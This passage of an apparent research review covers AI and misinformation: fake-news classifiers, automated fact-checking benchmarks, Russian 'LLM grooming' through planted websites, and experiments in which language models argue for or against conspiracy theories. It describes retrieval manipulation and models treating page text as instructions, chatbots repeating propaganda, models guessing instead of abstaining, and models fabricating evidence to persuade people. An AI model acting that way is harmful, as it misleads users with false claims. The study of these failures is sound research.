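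The second term is the average difference between the classifier's prediction for the original and its predictions for the two rewrites. It is zero only if style makes no difference to the prediction. For the third term, GPT-3.5 lists what is wrong with each false article, such as a lack of credible sources, and the classifier learns to predict that list.

The table compares F1 scores for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and SheepDog, which is built on RoBERTa. The restyled articles imitate CNN and the *National Enquirer*.

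| Test articles | RoBERTa | SheepDog |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, original | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| PolitiFact, restyled | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| GossipCop, original | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| GossipCop, restyled | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| LUN, original | 82.1% | 93.0% |
| LUN, restyled | 52.5% | 85.6% |

The restyled training articles account for nearly all the improvement. Without them, SheepDog scored only 53.3% on the restyled LUN articles, whereas removing the list of faults lowered its score by less than one point on each of the three collections. The method also worked when Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5 produced the training material, with an F1 score of 81.9% on restyled LUN articles. The large gain on LUN is probably exceptional, because its satire, hoaxes and propaganda have distinctive styles. On PolitiFact, restyling still lowered SheepDog's score by seven points.

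*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) took a similar approach and found that a language model was more useful for producing training articles than for judging news directly. But the comparison was with GPT-3.5, so a platform choosing a detector today would need to test a classifier trained on restyled articles against a current model before drawing the same conclusion.

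### What the text does not contain

Training on restyled articles removes a misleading clue, but it adds no information about what happened. A post that reads "The mayor resigned this morning" could be false on Monday and true on Tuesday. Any classifier given only those words, however good, must give them the same score on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them.

A general language model has an advantage over a simple classifier because it has learned many facts. It can reject a claim that cannabis oil cures cancer, even in a soberly written post, because the claim contradicts medical knowledge that predates the post. That knowledge doesn't help with claims about events that happened after the model's training ended.

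Small edits expose the same limit. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) altered *New York Times* articles by adding or removing "not" and similar negations. An edit could reverse an official's statement about guns in schools, for instance, and leave the rest of the article intact. They trained the classifier from Grover, an early news-writing model, on the altered articles. With two changes per article, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Later models would detect more of the contradictions that such edits create, but a reversed statement that fits the rest of the article creates no contradiction to detect.

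A large share of the claims researchers use to test detectors have this problem. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts and a language model examine claims from 29 collections. Each of the nine classified at least half of the claims as impossible to judge properly without looking something up. Some claims were too vague to check at all. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator.

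## Checking claims against evidence with a language model

Automated fact-checking gets around this limit by looking for evidence beyond the post, but it can go wrong at every step.

### One claim from speech to verdict

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a collection of 4,568 real claims for testing fact-checking software. Between them, 50 organisations had already checked the claims, and annotators recorded the evidence for each one as questions and answers. In one of the claims, from November 2020, the American congressman Morgan Griffith said that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years.

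A program first has to find such a claim in a speech or a stream of posts. It can miss claims that a speaker only implies, or select opinions that evidence can't settle. It also needs the speaker, date and place, because "our emissions fell" means something different in another country or year. A phrase such as "previous years" is vague even with those details.

Next, the program splits the claim into questions. The annotators asked when United States emissions dropped, how much the country emitted in 2007, and whether emissions rose after 2017. They found 7,371 million tonnes for 2007 and 6,472 million for 2017, a fall of 12%, then an estimated rise of 3.4% in 2018. Without the third question, a program would find only evidence in Griffith's favour.

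Finding evidence for a claim depends heavily on how the search is worded. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares different searches for the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six, searching with questions written by a model for nine, and searching with questions written by people for 16. A much longer list of queries found it for 19, but a model wrote some of those queries after seeing the annotators' answers. The researchers also collected an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim but could extract text from only 593.

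The program then has to weigh its sources. In Griffith's case, the figure for 2018 is a preliminary estimate and covers only carbon dioxide, while the other two figures cover all greenhouse gases. The program could mistakenly treat all three as equivalent. It could also count five articles that repeat one press release as five independent sources, or rely on a page that someone planted for it to find, a risk that Wei and colleagues describe.

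AVeriTeC allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The annotators chose the last for Griffith's claim. "Supported" would also be defensible, because even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, emissions would still have been 9% lower than in 2007. Annotators often disagreed on verdicts. Their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so no program could match everyone's judgement.

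Finally, the program explains its verdict. A good explanation lets readers check the sources, but it may not describe how the program reached its answer. In the best system of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, a model wrote the questions, answers and verdict together after the search had finished, so the questions played no part in finding the evidence, although they look like the steps of an investigation.

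Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step goes right 90% of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated, all six go right only 53% of the time.

### The AVeriTeC competition

For the 2025 competition, Akhtar and colleagues prepared 1,000 new claims from 2024. For each claim, they gave the competing teams a stored set of web pages published before the claim was made. The systems had to use open-weight models, run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim.

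A system scored a point only if its verdict was right and another language model judged that its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. Without the evidence requirement, a program that answered "refuted" every time would have scored about 72%, because that share of the claims was false.

| System | Seconds per claim | All claims | Claims about numbers | Claims with not enough evidence |
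|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.7 | 33.2% | 17% | 10% |
| HUMANE | 29.2 | 27.1% | 19% | 0% |
| Yellow Flash | 31.7 | 25.3% | 16% | 2% |
| FZIGOT | 18.5 | 24.4% | 15% | 7% |
| EFC | 7.0 | 20.5% | 16% | 0% |
| Checkmate | 22.7 | 20.4% | 16% | 0% |
| Organisers' baseline | 33.9 | 20.2% | – | – |
| OldJoe | 48.6 | 15.2% | 13% | 0% |

The winning system was much better at checking quotations (49%) than claims about numbers (17%), which made up 39% of the test. The last column is less reliable because it covers only 42 claims.

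The winner's score of 33% may understate how many of its checks were useful. Raters, most of them from the competing teams, reviewed 198 samples of the systems' evidence. They considered 79% of the samples mostly or very relevant, yet 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. Some systems had probably found different but equally good sources, which the scoring didn't credit. In another respect the test was too easy, because the stored pages always included the ones the annotators had used, whereas on the open web the necessary page may not exist.

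The results are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform. The winner used Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025. When the organisers replaced it with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.9%, but they hadn't adapted the system to GPT-4o, which is also old now. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, by Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), reports that a team won the previous competition with 63%. The lower winning score since then doesn't mean that systems have become worse, because the earlier competition allowed closed models and compared the wording of the evidence, a method whose results had almost no correlation with human ratings.

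*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that used 352 claims combining text with images. The best system scored 54.5% and the baseline 11.4%. Systems could search the live web and had to cover only 30% of the annotators' evidence, so the result is not comparable with the 2025 one. One of the winning team's steps was to use better software to read web pages, which gave it 24% more text about the claims' wording.

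### Political claims with and without help

The AVeriTeC systems had to work from evidence that predated each claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model can also find an existing fact-check. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already judged. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire" (for ridiculous falsehoods), or say they lacked information.

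Some of the models could search the web, and some were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers also tested every model with short summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the six labels, and its last column shows the scores when models were given six summaries.

| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
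|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 90% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 57% | 81% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 38% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 27% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 38% |

The models did very badly from memory alone. GPT-4o labeled 27% of claims correctly, while answering "false" every time would have scored 31%, though GPT-4o's figure apparently counts abstentions as errors. Reasoning made little consistent difference. Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, by about six percentage points on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did three points worse with reasoning. Web search greatly improved the GPT models but not Gemini, which gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

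The scores in the last column overstate how well the models can check claims, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries included the right one for 98% of claims, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the verdict. The smallest Llama model still failed at this most of the time. GPT-4o with web search had a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim.

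DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning. Their experiment supports this for claims that a fact-checker has already judged. It doesn't show that a model could have reached the verdict before PolitiFact did, and the AVeriTeC results suggest that doing so is much harder.

Some of the errors would hardly mislead anyone. Even with both search and summaries, GPT-4o applied "pants on fire" to only 64% of the claims that deserved it, and it seems to have labelled most of the others "false". The choice of sources could matter more to readers. The GPT models mostly cited outlets with high reliability ratings, but these leaned left. That might reflect a bias in the search or a real difference in reliability between outlets, but either way conservative readers may trust the verdict less.

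### When a checker should abstain

A fact-checker who can't settle a claim can decline to publish. A program needs the same option, because a wrong verdict on a true claim is itself misinformation, and it comes with the authority of a fact-check. Suppose that a correct verdict does an amount of good g and a wrong one an amount of harm h. If p is the chance that the verdict is correct, giving one is worthwhile only when:

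p > h / (g + h)

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

The systems in the AVeriTeC competition often gave a verdict when they should have abstained. Human raters thought the evidence was insufficient for a verdict in about 37 of the 198 samples, but the systems labelled the claim "supported" or "refuted" in 70% of those cases. DeVerna and colleagues found the same weakness when their search failed to retrieve the matching summary. They instructed models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a verdict anyway.

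Newer models differ enormously in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions from many fields and calculates:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of a partial answer or none, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. OpenAI's models used to guess even more. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

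A model can recall facts very well and still guess often when it does not know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. A model that answered only 40% correctly and guessed wrongly on a fifth of the rest would make about as many errors.

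The test measures recall of facts, not fact-checking with search. A model that guesses on a trivia question may or may not abstain when given ten irrelevant web pages. But the accuracy figures suggest that models now recall far more than those DeVerna and colleagues tested, so the earlier models' scores from memory alone are probably out of date.

### What fact-checkers hand over

Professional fact-checkers can hand some steps to a model without handing over the verdict. Full Fact, for instance, uses software for monitoring.

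Another such step is claim matching, or finding an earlier fact-check of the same claim. People often repeat debunked claims in new words. The software represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in an archive. In DeVerna and colleagues' archive of 24,451 summaries, the right summary was among the top three results for 96% of claims. But the researchers searched with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, and a loosely worded post would be harder to match. Claims with similar meanings, such as "emissions fell in 2017" and "emissions fell in 2018", can also have different verdicts, so a person should confirm the match.

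Models can also translate foreign posts and turn a fact-checker's notes into a draft. Someone still has to compare the draft with the source, because dropping the word "estimated" from a sentence about 2018 emissions, for example, would change the finding.

Some evidence isn't on the web. Fact-checkers had consulted experts on 30% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test. A program that only reads web pages can quote what an expert has already published, but it can't ask her about a new claim.

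DeVerna and colleagues note that the fact-checking site Snopes and other organisations are testing language models on political claims, despite little evidence that the models are reliable enough. Wei and colleagues recommend systems that keep people involved and give them a record to audit. According to Akhtar and colleagues, fact-checkers often cite cost as a major factor in deciding whether to adopt a tool.

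### The cost of a check

Neither the AVeriTeC competition nor DeVerna and colleagues' study timed professionals with and without a model. What a model could save depends on how long its drafts take to review and how many are usable:

time per claim with a model = R + (1 − p) × H

H is the time a person needs to check a claim by hand, R is the time needed to review a model's draft, and p is now the share of drafts that are usable. If a draft is not usable, the person starts again by hand. The model saves time only if p is greater than R / H.

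Suppose that a check takes four hours by hand and reviewing a model's draft takes one. If a third of drafts are usable, roughly the winning score in the AVeriTeC competition, the average time falls only to 3 hours 40 minutes. If three-quarters are usable, it falls to two hours. But if reviewing takes two hours and only a third are usable, using the model makes the work slower.

Misinformation producers face almost the same calculation, and R / H corresponds to the break-even point of roughly 1/α in Musser's model of their costs. Producers can use a larger share of their drafts and review them faster, because a false post only has to look plausible, which takes seconds to judge. A fact-checker has to open the sources and can't use a draft with even one wrong figure until someone corrects it.

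A machine check is cheap without human review. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. Pages in the AVeriTeC collection average 4,227 tokens, so reading ten of them and writing a 1,000-token verdict would cost about 9.5 cents, not counting search fees or extra reasoning. Reading everything stored for one claim would cost about $5, so a program has to select pages before it reads them.

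A 9.5-cent check happens to cost almost exactly as much as a usable post in the main example of Musser's model, where a person reviews every draft. A producer who skips the review pays only about 0.04 cents for a short post, less than 1/200 of the cost of a check. But a producer may need thousands of posts to spread one claim, and one check can cover them all if the software recognises them as rewordings of the same claim.

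Fact-checkers therefore struggle most when a producer invents many different claims. The man in Bangladesh who used Claude to write at least 300 false news stories needed only a short program. At four hours each, checking 300 stories by hand would take one person 30 working weeks. Fact-checkers could more quickly show that one site had invented a dozen stories and warn readers about the rest, but that works only while the stories have a visible common source.

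### Breaking news and languages with few sources

In the first hours after an event, there may be no reliable evidence. An archive of fact-checks won't cover a new claim, and web search mostly returns early reports that may all repeat the same mistake. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news and warn that performance on it may be worse. The AVeriTeC competition comes closer to testing this, because its evidence had to predate the claim, but people had already confirmed that there was enough evidence for a verdict.

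Older evidence can sometimes settle part of a new claim. If a post about today's flood includes a photograph from a flood five years ago, a reverse image search may find the original. Fact-checkers had used such searches for 67% of the claims in the 2026 image competition. Finding the original shows that the photograph is old, but not whether today's flood happened. For the rest of the claim, a program should give no verdict, list the evidence that would settle it, and check again later, because early evidence changes. Preliminary estimates like the one for 2018 emissions, for example, are often revised.

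Waiting may not help with claims in little-used languages. DeVerna and colleagues left out 55 Spanish-language fact-checks because they could not process them reliably, even though Spanish is one of the best-documented languages. Translating a claim into English before searching works well for rumours that spread internationally, such as a supposed cancer cure, but doesn't help much with a claim about a district official whom only a local radio station covers. The program may find nothing and wrongly treat that as proof that the claim is false, or it may find a single page that mentions the official and have nothing to compare it with.

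## False sources planted for models to find

A program that checks claims by searching the web treats the pages it finds as evidence, and anyone can publish a page, including a misinformation producer. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had falsely announced the capture, and no mainstream outlet had covered the subject. Mistral Large answered yes. Claude Sonnet 5 also relayed the announcement, but noted that every report it found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence of a capture.

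A false page can also influence a model that doesn't search the web, because developers train models on web text. A study in *Nature*, summarised in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of the Chinese-language media. This route is slower, though, because training takes months, while a new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it.

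### Attacker, defender and victim

Wei and colleagues distinguish three roles for language models. A model is an attacker when a producer uses it to write false stories or fabricate evidence for them, a defender when someone uses it to detect or check such stories, and a victim when a producer manipulates the model that does the checking. The same model can play all three roles if it writes a planted article and later relies on it in a fact-check.

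People can manipulate the sources a model uses, which of them it retrieves, or how it judges them. They may fabricate documents or slip them into a collection the model relies on. They may also push false pages up the search results or crowd out accurate ones. Even when the selection of pages is fair, fluent writing and plausible reasoning can mislead the model, and it may treat text on a page as part of the user's instructions.

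Upgrading the model may improve its judgment without improving the pages available to it. Wei and colleagues found published defences against fabricated evidence and some kinds of planted document, but they found none in the misinformation literature aimed directly at manipulated retrieval.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The network mainly mass-translates material from other pro-Kremlin sources, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, reports in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) that the network has more than 200 sites, uses AI to publish an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, and has spread 207 false claims.

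NewsGuard also gives an average of about 18,000 articles per false claim. That seems to be the yearly total of 3.6 million articles divided by roughly 200 claims, which would be right only if every article promoted one of the claims. Still, at the tenth of a cent per article that Williams and colleagues calculated for Gemini 1.0 Pro, writing 3.6 million articles would cost only $3,600.

The network's purpose is less certain than its size. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the main aim was probably to manipulate AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", rather than to reach human readers.

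A different operation provides more direct evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The agency planned to influence search engines and chatbots with sites resembling Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three sites aimed at Armenia existed before a hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show that the plan worked, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

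### NewsGuard's tests

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, according to Shumlianskyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). A later test included a fabricated news report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites, Euronews reported (2025).

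NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims from the news in general, using neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious questions designed to get around safeguards. The share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

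In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access. They chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the claim, which meant challenging it at the start, analysing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion.

Some of the failed responses were partly right. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its response, the chatbot mentioned that it had found no official confirmation.

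NPR also examined the first page of results from four search engines, and counted a page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. A human fact-checker who starts with a search engine therefore faces much the same problem as a program.

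A chatbot can also fail to debunk a falsehood without repeating it. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

### Planting or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that chatbots repeated false claims far less often. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, running each chatbot in four separate sessions in Britain and four in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented the Pravda material as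 one side of "conflicting reports".

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Answers to NewsGuard's questions contained 14 of the Pravda citations, and answers to the questions matching obscure stories contained 20. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had encountered "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

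This argument is only partly convincing. Planted pages should work best where no reliable page competes with them, so successful planting could produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates material however well Western media have covered the subject, whereas an operation trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. That is reasonable evidence about the network's strategy, but a page can mislead a model whether or not anyone intended it to.

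A model may also lack access to reporting that exists. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI companies' software, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

### How the questions determine the rate

The largest of these tests was also reassuring. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

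The think tank Demos ran a test using claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Test | Subject of the questions | Models or chatbots | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 70–71% |
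| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | Claims from Russian influence operations | 10 | 20% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | 5 | About 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives | 5 | Under 10% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 4 | 5% |

The choice of questions probably explains more of the higher rates in earlier work than its small scale, which Greene and Shapiro mainly blame. A small sample makes a rate less precise, but not systematically higher. GDI looked for subjects that only pro-Kremlin sites covered, and it also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims.

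How a question is worded matters as much as its subject. NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI Chatbot Repeats Falsehoods Half the Time* reports a test of Mistral's chatbot in French, using ten neutral, ten leading and ten malicious questions. The chatbot repeated false information in response to 10% of the neutral questions, 70% of the leading ones and 90% of the malicious ones, or 57% overall. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask each kind of question, but if 90% of real questions were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the overall rate would be 16%.

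The developers of an automated fact-checker can make every question neutral, which should help a lot. But fact-checkers look into claims because they are new, disputed or suspicious, so they will encounter gaps in coverage more often than someone asking ordinary questions about Ukraine. Mistral got GDI's question about Volnoye wrong even though the question was neutral.

### Defences and their cost in coverage

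The most impressive result for a defence comes from NewsGuard, which sells the defence. The company gave a model its reliability ratings of 35,000 publishers, so that answers would draw only on acceptable sources, and a database of debunked claims. On 30 questions about Russian falsehoods, ordinary chatbots repeated the false claim 20% of the time, while the protected model never did. With only 30 questions, the protected model's true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

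NewsGuard added both protections at once, so its test can't show how much each contributed. GDI tested source blocking alone, using a list of 191 sites. The list cut the number of answers for which those sites appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but it suggests that the database of debunked claims may have accounted for most of the effect in NewsGuard's test.

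Chatbots can also cite a blocked site's material when it is posted elsewhere. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, according to The Decoder.

These protections have different drawbacks. A database of debunked claims excludes no honest source, but it helps only after someone has debunked the claim. A rule that accepts only rated publishers also works on new claims, but it could exclude the only local radio station that covers a district official.

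Another approach is to compare independent sources. Wei and colleagues describe systems that judge each page separately before combining the results, but they don't report how much this reduces errors. Comparison should help when each page is more likely to be true than false. Suppose a program reads five pages and follows the majority. If each page independently has a 20% chance of being false, most of the five will be false only 6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, as it might be where mainly propagandists cover a subject, most will be false 94% of the time, which is worse than trusting a single page.

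Provenance checks, which trace a claim to its origin, can reveal when several pages copy one report. Claude did this informally when it noted that all its reports on Volnoye came from Russian state media. But a model's links are an incomplete record of what it used. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing anything, and NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. A program could require two independent, reliable sources for every verdict, but would then have to leave many obscure claims undecided.

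Publishing more reliable material increases coverage instead of reducing it. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks are in the training data. But people have to check each claim.

Planted sources therefore reduce the gains from automated checking but don't eliminate them. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims concern well-reported subjects, where a program is wrong 5% of the time, and that the other ten concern poorly reported subjects, where it is wrong half the time. It would make an average of 4.5 mistakes on the first group and five on the second, so a tenth of the claims would cause more than half the errors. Declining to judge those ten would avoid five wrong verdicts but also lose five right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more harm than a right one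 does good.

However, the program would have to recognise the gaps, and the systems in the AVeriTeC competition often gave verdicts on insufficient evidence. A producer can also raise the share of claims that fall in gaps by inventing stories about villages that no reporter visits.

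## Persuading people of falsehoods and correcting them

Once a false claim gets past detectors and fact-checkers, its effect depends on whether readers believe it. A correction is useful only if it changes someone's mind. Researchers have measured how well language models persuade people of false claims and how well they correct false beliefs, and in 2026 one team compared the two directly.

### Propaganda written by GPT-3

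In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six short articles from covert, probably state-aligned campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as a guide to style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each topic.

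In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and rated their agreement with the main points. One of these points was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. For comparison, they also rated the main points of the other four articles without reading anything about them.

| What participants read | Agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
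| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the main point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better-edited instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of each three articles from the edited instructions | 52.7% |

The last row probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness. The researchers identified the best articles from the participants' own answers, so some may have scored well by luck, and a propagandist would have to guess which ones would do well. The other rows suggest that GPT-3 roughly matched the people who wrote the originals, as it did at DC Weekly. It helped mainly by saving labour.

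The rise of about 20 percentage points is large, but participants answered immediately after reading, and Goldstein and colleagues report no follow-up. Another topic was whether sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, and few Americans probably had firm views on that. People who already hold an opinion are presumably harder to persuade.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

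Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

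In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old beliefs. Even if the 14% who did not reply had fully returned to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

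These are the original figures, and the study has since needed correcting. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected release, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the article. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

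Other variations on the experiment had similar results. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways, with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists when people think the model is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots work even though people can tell they are AI. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to antisemitism, a much older kind of prejudice.

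### The same model arguing for and against

If a model can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it might also talk them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both with the same method in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether models help misinformation producers more than detectors.

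Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Choosing undecided people made the comparison fair, because neither side started with committed believers or sceptics. An automated check with web search classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

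The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, and the second used the ordinary GPT-4o. The instructions in both explicitly allowed the model to make up evidence. In the third, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models, which were again allowed to make up evidence. The table shows the average change in belief in points. The last column shows what share of the checkable claims supporting the conspiracy theory were rated false by an automated fact-checker.

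| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

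In the first two experiments, the two effects were about the same size, with no statistically significant difference between them. On average, the debunking model gained no advantage from arguing for the truth. OpenAI's safeguards also made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory 97% of the time, as often as the version without safety training.

Promoting a theory made many people a little more open to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less give it up, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

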